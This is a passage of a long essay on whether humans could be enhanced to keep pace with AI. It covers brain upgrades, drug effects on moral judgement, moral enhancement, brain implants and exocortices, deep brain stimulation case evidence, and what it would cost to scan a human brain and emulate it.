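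Small gains might lead to larger ones. One commenter suggested that raising the average IQ by two standard deviations would produce many more people able to work on the next improvement. Someone replied that an adult who became that much cleverer overnight would still need perhaps ten years to learn a new field. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* argues that the hard part is finding any method that really raises general intelligence, and that such a method could probably be made strong.

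### Enlarging a bird

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, compares upgrading a human brain with enlarging a bird. Building a Boeing 747 from scratch is difficult, but enlarging a living bird by stages until it was as big and as fast as a 747, while keeping it alive and reasonably comfortable, would be far harder. Anyone who could do that would already understand flight well enough to build the aircraft. He concludes that superhuman AI will probably come before radically enhanced humans, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might then do the upgrading.

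Yudkowsky has also argued that such upgrades to the brain would be dangerous. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so an apparent improvement may upset the balance between them. People with Williams syndrome, who lack a small region of chromosome 7, have a smaller rear cortex but nearly normal frontal lobes. They tend to be talkative and extremely sociable, and as children they show little fear of strangers. Many never learn basic arithmetic. One explanation is that signals from the frontal lobes have more influence because the rest of the cortex is weaker. If so, just changing the relative size of brain regions can change whom a person trusts and what holds their attention. Yudkowsky expects each further modification to be riskier than the last, as the brain becomes less able to tolerate change, and he thinks people might not notice their goals shifting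 a little at a time.

One reply to the worry about value drift is that human brains already vary a great deal. The most gifted mathematicians reason far better than the average person, yet they love their children and dislike pain like everybody else. Germline methods rely on this variation, because they copy gene variants that healthy people already carry. Benson-Tilsen thinks value drift is a much greater danger for emulations, which engineers would have to assemble and adjust, than for methods that start with a normal brain.

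This is a good reply for gains of two or three standard deviations, because many people already have such abilities and we can see how they turned out. It offers little reassurance about a gain of seven, because there is nobody like that to observe. A commenter on the survey made the same complaint more generally, arguing that the unsolved problem in AI alignment is how to increase a mind's intelligence without changing what it wants, and that this problem remains when the mind is human. The philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement but accepts moderate enhancement.

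### Drugs that change moral judgement

Drugs can change people's moral judgements without making them more intelligent. In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues tested citalopram, a common antidepressant that increases serotonin activity by slowing serotonin's removal from the gaps between neurons. The study had 24 healthy volunteers, according to NEJM Clinician. Siegel and Crockett (2013) write in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* that each volunteer took citalopram, a placebo, and atomoxetine, a drug that acts on another chemical messenger, noradrenaline. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which.

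The volunteers then judged dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. Some were impersonal, such as whether to pull a switch to send a runaway trolley towards one worker instead of five. Others were personal, such as whether to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body. Volunteers were less willing to endorse the harm on citalopram than on either of the other pills, but only in the personal dilemmas. The effect came almost entirely from people who scored high on an empathy questionnaire.

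These were hypothetical cases, and 24 people is a small sample. Crockett's group later ran a larger experiment with real pain and money, reported in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015). They gave 89 volunteers either citalopram or a placebo. Each volunteer made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. Sometimes the shocks would go to the volunteer and sometimes to an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried it out.

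Leaving aside an adjustment for people's dislike of losses, the researchers modelled the value of switching to the other option as

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ measures aversion to harm. Someone with a κ of zero would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ near one would give up a great deal to prevent a single shock. Each volunteer had one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's.

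Volunteers on the placebo wanted about 35p for each shock to themselves and 44p for each shock to the stranger. Those on citalopram wanted 60p and 73p. Over the whole experiment, people on the drug chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger. The drug did not change their pain thresholds. In a second group of 86, people who took levodopa, which raises dopamine, chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than those on the placebo. They also no longer showed a clear preference for hurting themselves over hurting the stranger.

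Citalopram made people willing to give up more money to prevent pain, by similar proportions whether the pain was their own or a stranger's. This looks more like a general dislike of harm than greater concern for others. Levodopa changed how people weighed a stranger's pain against their own, which is closer to a change in values, but its effect was weaker and only just statistically significant (p = 0.040). The 2015 experiment supports the 2010 result but is not an independent replication, because Crockett led both and the tasks differed.

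Experiments with other drugs, and a genetic study, have had mixed results. Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2013), in *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement*, found that 40 mg of propranolol, a heart drug, also made people less willing to approve of harming one person for the greater good. In tests on groups of 41 and 31 people, the sedative lorazepam affected moral choices but not moral judgements of harm (*Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*). Armbruster, Lesch and Strobel, in *The long and the short of it*, compared 157 people with different versions of a gene that affects serotonin and found no overall difference in moral judgement. Single doses can evidently shift some moral choices for a few hours, but these studies do not show whether years of treatment, or a permanent genetic change, would alter what a person cares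 about.

### Moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that people should try to use such effects deliberately. They say human morality evolved in small groups and favours relatives, neighbours and the near future. Modern technology lets a few people kill millions, and doing great harm is usually easier than doing equally great good. Making everyone cleverer would put that power within reach of more people, including malicious ones. Persson and Savulescu therefore want both ordinary moral education and research into moral enhancement, which would use drugs or genetic changes, if safe ones can be found, to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Their argument applies even more strongly to the superhuman scenario, which would increase ability more than anything they had in mind.

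The philosopher John Harris makes the best-known objection, that goodness is worth little unless people are free to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that people who are kind by temperament are no less free than anyone else, since they could act cruelly but don't want to. Their reply seems right for a drug that strengthens a motive, but not for one that makes certain acts impossible.

Harris also questioned whether anybody knows which changes are improvements. He and Sarah Chan argued that serotonin drugs might make people morally worse. They cited Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on Flight 253 while others stayed in their seats, and asked whether he would have done so if he had been averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation* answers that the evidence about citalopram concerned hypothetical harm to innocent victims, in cases where people disagree about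 the right answer. Schuringa faced no such dilemma, and the other passengers stayed seated because they were afraid, not because they morally opposed stopping a terrorist. The shock experiment has since shown effects on real choices, but the person who received the shocks was also innocent, so the reply still holds.

Siegel and Crockett report that citalopram made people less willing to endorse killing one person to save several, and more willing to accept unfair offers in a bargaining game. A person who thinks that saving five lives justifies killing one, and that cheats deserve punishment, would count both effects as moral damage, while a pacifist might welcome them. Moral enhancement also conflicts with preserving values exactly as they are, because its supporters think that current human values are not good enough. A person's own endorsement on reflection could justify it, but the first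 dose will slightly change the person who decides about the second.

### Gandhi and the pills

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates this with a story about Gandhi. He is offered a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, and he refuses because he doesn't want people to die. He is then offered the same sum for a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. He might even be willing to take five such pills, planning to stop at 95% of his original pacifism. But by the time he decides about the sixth pill, he cares a little less about pacifism, and 90% seems tolerable. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with a slightly more violent successor, he eventually becomes a murderer.

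If each pill removes 1% of the remaining reluctance, the share left after n pills is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 95% after five pills, 50% after 69, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500.

This calculation assumes that every change pushes in the same direction. If each step were as likely to strengthen the commitment by 1% as to weaken it, the changes would mostly cancel, and after 100 steps the typical shift would be around 10%. So it matters whether anything favours one direction. Gandhi's pills do, because someone pays him to take them. An enhancement that people bought to get ahead at work might too, if a little less concern for others made them more productive.

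According to the essay, Gandhi's best option is to choose a stopping point in advance and bind himself to it. He could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep that oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. The line at five is arbitrary, but once he has committed to it, he can no longer tell himself that one more pill makes no difference. He might also treat the first pill as a decision about the whole series, since he can predict that each later self will reason much as he does. Then he should refuse the first pill unless he has a reliable way to stop.

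An outside check works better than an oath, because the friend hasn't taken any pills. The friend also needs to compare Gandhi after each pill with the original Gandhi. A psychological test that detects only changes of more than 5% would miss the change from one pill to the next, but it would detect the difference from the original after the sixth pill. The same method would suit people who enhance themselves in stages. Before each stage, someone who had not changed could compare the person's choices with a record made at the start, and the person could agree beforehand that a bad result would stop the process.

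A fixed stopping point would block moral growth as well as drift, so Ruth might never come to care about animals. A reviewer could let her explain the change first, but a cleverer Ruth would also be better at inventing excuses. The friend must also be able to enforce the agreement, which becomes harder as the enhanced person grows more capable, and the friend may come under pressure to take the pills too. Stopping may not reverse the changes already made. A single dose of citalopram wears off, but a surgeon who replaces part of someone's cortex cannot restore the old tissue. It helps that biological enhancement is slow, because the friend has months or years to examine each change before the next one.

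## Implants that extend the brain

No brain implant has yet made a healthy person more intelligent, but implants look like a quicker way to get the large gains that biological methods have not delivered. Engineers can improve a device much faster than biologists can grow new tissue, and users can usually switch a device off.

Some implants read commands from the brain and pass them to a computer or robotic arm, and several companies are testing these in paralysed people. Stimulators send electrical pulses into nervous tissue, and surgeons have fitted them for decades. Replacement devices do a calculation that damaged brain tissue can no longer do, and researchers have tried one for memory in short hospital experiments. Nobody has built a device that adds thinking capacity the brain never had, which the superhuman scenario needs.

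### Reading commands

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes the best-known device for reading commands from the brain. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first one in January 2024. Vance's *The Merge* describes how a surgeon removed a circle of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. The electrodes pick up signals from nearby neurons. Software learns which signals go with the intention to move in each direction, and moves a cursor to match. The implant does the job of a computer mouse and does no thinking for Arbaugh, though Vance calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg". According to TeslaMagz, most of the threads partly withdrew from their original positions early on, which made the decoding worse until Neuralink adapted its software.

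Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*, and more than 30 by November. That month the company announced that American regulators had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. The company did not say how many people would take part or when the trial would end. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), participants type at up to 40 words a minute, and the target in a separate speech trial is 140. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the implant has a good safety record.

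Academic groups have already decoded speech with high accuracy. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that a man with ALS had used 256 implanted electrodes to turn his attempted speech into text, with up to 97.5% of the words correct.

Merge Labs wants to read from much more of the brain without pushing anything into it. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* explains that electrodes detect only nearby neurons, reach at most a few millimetres deep, and cause scarring that weakens their signals over time. Ultrasound penetrates many centimetres and can pick out details about 100 microns across, though a cube of cortex that size holds a few dozen neurons. Merge hopes to give neurons proteins that make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound, but no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough across the brain. The company has raised $252 million, and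 its co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years.

Other plans are similarly early. Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2000 that people would have billions of nanobots in their brains by 2029, is now advising Subsense, a start-up developing an interface that needs no surgery. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that users would snort nanoparticles. Neuralink received a patent in November 2026 for an interface made of living cells (Inside BCI, *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface*, 2026). Surgeons would lay laboratory-grown neurons on the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. The device would read these neurons with a camera or electrodes and send signals back with light. This might avoid the damage that threads cause, but the patent doesn't show that the method works in people.

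### Stimulating the brain and replacing its functions

Stimulators can achieve a lot with very little information because the brain learns to interpret a crude signal. Sotala and Valpola (2012) note in *Coalescing Minds* that cochlear implants use only 16 to 22 electrodes, yet let many deaf people understand everyday speech without lip-reading.

A newer device, PRIMA, stimulates the retina of people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Special glasses project near-infrared light onto a chip under the retina, which converts it into electrical pulses. According to 财联社's *脑机接口迎重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, in a trial with 38 patients, 80% could see significantly better with the device after a year. PRIMA received European approval in July 2026. Its maker, Science Corporation, describes it as a brain-computer interface, but it is implanted in the eye, not the brain.

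Replacing part of the brain itself is harder. The hippocampus, deep in each half of the brain, helps turn experiences into lasting memories. Within it, signals pass from an area called CA3 to one called CA1. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center and the University of Southern California reported the first human test of a prosthesis that imitates this signaling. The eight volunteers had epilepsy, and doctors had already placed electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures.

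Each volunteer looked at an image, waited while the screen went blank, and then tried to pick the image out from several others. The researchers recorded neurons in CA3 and CA1 and built a mathematical model that predicted CA1's activity from CA3's in trials the volunteer answered correctly. In later trials, they stimulated CA1 with the model's predicted pattern while the volunteer studied the image. Short-term memory improved by 37% over the baseline, and longer retention improved by 35% in a second test.

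In 2024, Brent Roeder and colleagues tried a simpler model in 14 people with epilepsy. Each stimulation pattern was meant to help them remember one category of picture, such as animals or tools. Memory changed significantly in about 22% of the combinations of person and category, with almost twice as many improvements as declines. Among people with poor memories who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, it changed in 38% of the combinations, with more than four times as many improvements as declines.

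The pattern of pulses seems to matter. When Joshua Jacobs and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region in 49 people in 2016 without matching the pulses to anything, memory got worse. But all these experiments were short, and everyone in them had epilepsy. Hampson's method also takes its patterns from the person's own successes, so it might help someone perform at their best more often, but it has no obvious way to take them beyond that.

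### How much information can get through

Typists count five characters as a word, and the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per character, because most letters are easy to guess. Typing at 40 words a minute therefore delivers about 3.3 bits a second (40 × 5 ÷ 60). Neuralink's target of 140 words a minute would deliver about 12.

Any device that reads intentions may be limited to about 10 bits a second. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimate that people act at about that rate whether they are typing, talking or playing a video game, although their senses take in around a billion bits a second. An implant cannot transmit intentions faster than its user forms them. To transmit more, it would need to pick up something richer, such as mental images or half-formed thoughts, and nobody knows how to decode those reliably.

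An implant that worked as part of the mind would also need far more connections. The corpus callosum, which joins the halves of the brain, contains 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and Sotala and Valpola think that joining two minds would probably take at least millions. They call this "merely one of scaling up", but current implants are far from that scale. A leading human implant had 96 electrodes in 2006, and Neuralink's had 1,024 in 2024, a doubling about every five years. At that rate, implants would reach a million electrodes in about fifty years and 200 million in over ninety. A new method such as ultrasound might be much faster, but this trend gives no reason to expect that implants will soon let people keep up with AI.

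Sending information into the brain is harder than reading it out. A pulse from an electrode activates whichever cells are nearby, and outside the areas for sensation and movement, researchers rarely know what a given pattern of activity would mean.

### The exocortex

Sotala and Valpola propose getting around this problem by letting the brain and the implant learn each other's signals. Their exocortex would process information in the same way as the cortex. They argue that most areas of the cortex run variations of one general method, so engineers would not have to copy hundreds of different designs. When surgeons rerouted nerves in young animals, the area that normally handles sound developed responses to visual signals instead. Adults who wear a tongue display that turns images into patterns of touch feel a tickle at first, and later something like sight.

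Connecting the exocortex would achieve nothing at first, because it and the brain could not yet interpret each other's signals. Each would have to learn from experience what the other's activity predicts. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years, like recovering from a brain injury.

They then rely on a theory of attention called biased competition. Each area of the cortex mainly represents whatever its own inputs suggest. When those inputs fit several interpretations, signals from other areas favor one of them, so the whole cortex tends to settle on the same object or event. An exocortex would join in this process if it followed the same rules and had enough connections for it and the brain to influence each other's interpretations. The user would not feel that some of their thinking was happening elsewhere, just as nobody feels which part of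 their brain a memory is in.

Over the following years, memories and skills would spread into the exocortex, much as memories already move from the hippocampus to the cortex. As the biological cortex aged and failed, the exocortex could gradually take over its work, until the person could survive without the biological cortex. The parts of the brain beneath the cortex would need replacements too.

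Two people whose exocortices shared a standard interface could also link them. A light link might carry images or abstract ideas faster than speech, while a deeper one could give each person access to the other's memories. With full integration, two people might become one mind with one stream of attention. Sotala and Valpola compare this to reversing the operation that cuts the corpus callosum, which they say leaves two separate minds in one head. That interpretation is disputed. In 2017 Yaïr Pinto and colleagues tested two people who had undergone the operation and found that they could report objects anywhere in their field of view, using either hand or speech, though they could not compare objects on opposite sides. It is therefore unclear whether the operation creates two minds, and connecting two brains may not be enough to merge two people into one.

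An important advantage of an exocortex for preserving values is that it would start out blank and learn from one person, so its values would derive from that person's. While the person's biological brain was alive, the older structures beneath the cortex, which do much to drive motivation, would stay in place. But adult brains are less adaptable than young ones. An adult who loses the brain area for colour vision does not regain colour vision, and an adult cortex might never fully integrate with an exocortex.

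Linking minds is riskier. Sotala and Valpola imagine two communists who merge to promote their shared cause, then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Merging could also create new preferences that neither person could have predicted, so neither could have endorsed them in advance. Sotala and Valpola suggest that parents might link to their children to pass on their experience and values, which would be a far more powerful form of conditioning than anything C. S. Lewis had in mind. Copying memories and skills without the preferences attached to them might be safer, but nobody knows whether these can be separated.

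### Would the machine part swamp the human part?

Sotala and Yampolskiy list merging with machines among the most promising medium-term responses to the risks of advanced AI. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thinks merging is pointless because computers could become so much more powerful than brains that any hybrid would hardly differ from a pure machine. Kurzweil favours merging but has similarly argued that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a few more decades.

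Suppose the brain counts as one unit of computing power, and the implant starts at one unit and doubles n times. The brain's share of the whole is then

1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

The brain's share starts at half. After ten doublings, the implant has 1,024 units and the brain's share is about 0.1%. After twenty, it is about one part in a million. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, concludes that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines "will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely."

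However, a system's share of the computation does not determine its share of control. The hypothalamus makes up about 0.3% of the brain's weight, yet it drives hunger, thirst and much of sexual behaviour. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons but has much less to do with what people want. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had no cerebellum, and so lacked most of the neurons in a normal brain. She walked unsteadily and slurred her speech, but she had married, had a daughter and lived an ordinary life with human aims.

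A small brain could therefore direct a huge implant, if the implant were built to serve it. The hypothalamus has its influence because the rest of the brain evolved to respond to it, and even so, people sometimes override their hunger, as hunger strikers do. An implant would have no such evolutionary history. Even an implant that always obeyed the brain could undermine its control, because the brain would depend on the implant for much of the information behind its decisions.

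Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, expresses this worry in a simple model. If Φ is the brain's processing capacity and I is the information it exchanges with the implant, then I cannot exceed Φ, because the brain has to process everything it exchanges. The user's capacity to give genuine consent is some increasing function g of both, so

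g(Φ, I) ≤ g(Φ, Φ)

The right-hand side does not depend on the implant, so a bigger implant cannot raise the limit. This result depends on Kitamura's assumption that any processing that determines whether consent is valid must happen in the user's own brain. He does not defend that assumption, and it may be too strict, since patients can consent to an operation without understanding every step. But patients can also check a surgeon's record with other people, while someone checking their own implant would be using the implant to do it.

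So the brain could keep control despite its small share, but supervision gets harder each time the implant's capacity doubles. A brain that can inspect one unit of work could check everything a one-unit implant does but only about a thousandth of what a 1,024-unit implant does, and it would have to trust the rest. An exocortex that had spent years learning one person's values would deserve more trust than a machine built with its aims already set.

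### Cyborg values

The engineer Kevin Warwick suspected that an implant could change its user's values even if the human part stayed in charge. In 2002, as an experiment on himself, he had surgeons connect an array of 100 electrodes to a nerve in his left arm. He used it to control a robotic hand over the internet, sense the distance of objects with ultrasound, and exchange simple signals with his wife, who had electrodes in her own arm. In *Cyborg Morals, Cyborg Values, Cyborg Ethics* (2003), he argued that people whose nervous systems were part machine might come to hold values distinct from human ones. He also worried about how much they would care about people without implants.

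A new sense mainly changes what someone notices and believes, which need not affect their values. A permanent link to other minds seems more likely to change their values, because it changes who they spend time with. Drifted Ruth, for example, lost her concern for others by spending her time among faster minds. Warwick's experiment lasted only about three months and involved a nerve in the arm, so it is poor evidence either way.

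### What deep brain stimulation does to people

Deep brain stimulation provides much better evidence, because well over a hundred thousand people have had it, many for years. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a battery in the chest, which sends steady pulses. In Parkinson's disease the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a lentil-sized structure that helps control movement and also affects mood and impulse control.

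Stimulation can change what a person likes. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder who had never cared much for music. Some months after his stimulator was switched on, he heard a Johnny Cash song and from then on listened to almost nothing else. Whenever the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. This was a change of taste, by the distinction Katja Grace drew with broccoli, and probably a harmless one.

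In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported a more troubling case. Stimulation relieved a 62-year-old man's Parkinson's symptoms but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Without it, he was clear-headed but bedridden. No adjustment gave him both movement and a stable mood, so his doctors switched the stimulator off and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors had asked the unaltered man to decide about the altered one, much as Gandhi's friend would judge Gandhi after each pill.

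It is hard to say how common such changes are. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients before and after surgery, and reported in 2006 that 19 felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves afterwards. In a 2015 study by Catharine Lewis and colleagues, 6 of 27 patients thought their personality had changed, while 10 of 23 caregivers thought the patient's personality had changed. Both samples are small, but the 2015 study suggests that other people may notice changes the patient misses.

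Other researchers think the danger is exaggerated. In 2018, Frédéric Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles for evidence that deep brain stimulation changes personality, identity or autonomy. They found many philosophical papers that assumed it does and very few studies that tested it. Much of the debate rested on a handful of case reports that authors kept citing. Parkinson's disease can itself change personality, and so can the drugs for it, which doctors usually reduce after surgery. Someone who can suddenly walk again may also have good reasons to want a different life.

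The sceptics seem right that dramatic changes are uncommon. But in the strongest cases, the change appeared when the stimulator was on and vanished when it was off, so the evidence does not depend on surveys. A few electrodes in the right place can evidently alter what a person likes or how recklessly they act. This supports the point that small brain regions have a lot of control, and it means an implant would not need much computing power to change somebody's values.

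### Whose goals the implant serves

An implant that runs a trained AI contains something a simple stimulator does not, namely tendencies that somebody else's training gave it. Speech implants already show this on a small scale. The decoder estimates which sounds the user was trying to make, and a language model, which has learned from huge amounts of other people's text, helps to choose between possible sentences. In a simplified form, the system picks the sentence w with the highest value of

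log P(signals | w) + α log P(w)

The first term measures how well the sentence fits the brain signals. The second measures how likely the sentence is according to the language model, and α sets how much that counts. Suppose a woman tries to say "I hate my son's cooking". The signals favour "hate" over "ate" by three to one, but the language model gives "I ate my son's cooking" ten times the probability of the sentence she intended. With α set to 1, the system prints "ate".

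She can see the mistake on the screen and correct it. If an implant fed its conclusions directly into her thinking, she might have no separate record of what she had meant. Her brain would also adapt to the AI over the years, as Sotala and Valpola expect any cortex to adapt to its extension, so the AI's habits would gradually become her own. Those habits would reflect what its developers had rewarded in training, which might be accuracy or keeping customers subscribed. Unlike a blank exocortex, such an implant would bring in values that did not come from hers.

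The developers could also change it later with a software update, which could do to millions of people overnight what the technician did to Rewired Ruth. Most of them might have agreed to this in the terms of service. Companies are already planning for AI in this role. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* describes an implant for restoring speech and computer control, on a platform that the company expects will later support "direct AI interaction". OpenAI writes in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it is funding Merge because brain-computer interfaces will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. It adds that high-bandwidth interfaces will benefit from "AI operating systems that can interpret intent". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also co-founded Merge. A system that interprets intent has to infer what its user wants, and whoever trains it has a great deal of influence over what it infers.

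Users also depend on the maker staying in business. The American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, leaving more than 350 people with devices that nobody would repair. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of coming seizures, and she came to feel it was part of her. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy the device, but surgeons removed the implant. Hers only gave warnings, whereas someone who had moved much of their memory onto an exocortex could not give it up and remain the same person.

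## What it takes to scan a brain and run it on a computer

Uploading goes further than any implant, because the person would no longer need a living brain. The most advanced attempts so far involve worms and fruit flies. Researchers have mapped the wiring of their nervous systems, but models built from these maps reproduce only a few reflexes and simple behaviours.

### Emulation and simulation

Uploading requires an emulation, which reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A simulation also matches the outputs, but may produce them in a completely different way. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

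A language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if someone asked it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up a memory, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that it couldn't. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. Training an AI on a person's writings could therefore preserve many of their ideas, but it would not reliably preserve their values.

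Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Some researchers think neurons and their connections are enough, while others would include individual molecules. Schons argues in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that any emulation needs at least the wiring diagram, an accurate model of the neurons' activity, some non-neuronal cells and signals such as hormones, and the changes in wiring that activity causes. No existing model has all of these, and one that did could still be a poor copy if its parts had the wrong settings.

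### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers start by recording the activity of neurons in living animals, either with electrodes or by genetically altering the neurons to glow when active. The best optical methods can follow about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons, 20 times a second. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, and even in a tiny worm the most anyone has recorded is about half. Recording a whole human brain would mean reading each of its 86 billion neurons perhaps 200 times a second, or 17.2 trillion readings every second.

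Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording to stay extremely difficult in mammals. They propose using small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour, then applying the results to larger brains. A human emulation would depend heavily on this step, which Schons calls speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

The next steps require a dead brain. Technicians fix it with chemicals to preserve its structure, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron through them. Because the software sometimes mistakes one neuron for several or two for one, people check the tracing. The result is a connectome, a complete map of which neurons connect to which.

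Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells clearly but show little of their chemistry. Expansion microscopy avoids this problem by soaking the tissue in an absorbent polymer, like the one in nappies, that swells the tissue to as much as twenty times its original size. Ordinary light microscopes can then show the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals, and fluorescent dyes can reveal which proteins each synapse contains.

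Finally, modellers choose equations for each neuron and adjust them until the model's activity resembles the recordings. A single digital neuron has at least hundreds of adjustable numbers, and a detailed one may have millions. The modellers then connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that its commands produce movement and the movement changes its sensory input. If the body behaves wrongly, they know the model is missing something.

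### Why scanning destroys the brain

Tracing every synapse takes a resolution of about 15 nanometres. Ordinary light microscopes blur anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, and the best microscopes for living tissue reach only about a millimetre deep. Brain scanners can image the whole head, but their finest resolution is roughly 100,000 nanometres. Electron microscopes produce sharp enough images, but electrons cannot pass through thick tissue, so the brain has to be sliced. Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue to reveal finer detail, uses chemicals that no living brain would survive.

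Kurzweil's nanobots would avoid all this, but nobody has built them. Moravec's robot surgeon also destroyed the brain, but it removed each layer only after the patient had checked the copy of that layer. Current methods don't allow such a check because the person is dead before the microscope takes its first picture. If the technicians later find that they should have labelled another protein, they can't scan the same brain again.

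### What a human scan would cost

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, each cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points, so the whole brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹. With two bytes for each point, the images would take up

1.2 × 10²¹ × 2 = 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes

or 2.4 zettabytes, in the middle of the range of 2 to 2.8 that Zanichelli and colleagues give. Almost all of this is redundant. A description of the wiring itself, with its roughly 170 trillion synapses, would fit into a few petabytes, about a millionth as much.

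Time is a bigger problem. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging it would take about 240,000 microscope-years. Finishing in ten years would require about 24,000 electron microscopes, at half a million to ten million dollars each.

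Expansion microscopy uses cheaper equipment. The best version that can trace every neuron images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take some 900,000 microscope-years. Other light microscopes collect data 56 times as fast, but not yet at a fine enough resolution. If engineers could combine that speed with the resolution needed, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. Sixteen thousand microscopes at $250,000 each would cost $4 billion and finish the scan in a year. Extra rounds of protein labelling would increase the time and cost in proportion.

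Tracing neurons used to cost far more than imaging them. The Wellcome Trust put the imaging of a mouse brain at $200 million to $300 million, and the human checking of the traced neurons at $7 billion to $21 billion. Checking a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours. At that rate, 86 billion human neurons would take 3.4 trillion hours. A tool called PATHFINDER, which Google released in 2025, reduces this work about eightyfold by rejecting traced shapes that don't look like real neurons. That would still leave more than 40 billion hours, or roughly 20 million working years. A human scan therefore needs software that hardly ever makes mistakes. The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier for software to tell apart by giving each one its own combination of coloured proteins.

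The full cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on small animals. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The price would have to fall another ten-thousandfold, to one cent per neuron, for a human connectome to cost about a billion dollars. Schons thinks automatic checking is close. He estimates that with it, the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, and later ones tens of billions.

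### The computer

The computing needed depends on how much detail the model includes. In a moderately detailed model, each neuron has five electrical compartments, and each synapse grows briefly stronger or weaker with use. The computer updates everything 10,000 times a second. A synapse needs about 8 operations per update, or 80,000 a second, and a neuron needs about 3.45 million a second. The total is

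(1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 80,000) + (8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 million) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The estimated processing power needed is about 700 times Kurzweil's estimate for the brain and more than a million times Moravec's. Synapses account for 98% of it.

Most of these operations are unnecessary, because a typical neuron fires only about once a second. A more efficient program would update each synapse only when a signal arrived, calculating in one step how the synapse had changed since the last signal. That takes about 100 operations per signal instead of 80,000 a second, and reduces the total for the whole brain to about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, nearly all of them for the neurons.

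Storage does not shrink in the same way, because the computer has to keep the state of every synapse even when it is inactive. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. Nvidia's H100 AI chip performs 67 trillion general-purpose operations a second, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and can read about 3 terabytes a second from that memory. One emulation running at normal human speed would therefore need roughly the following numbers of chips.

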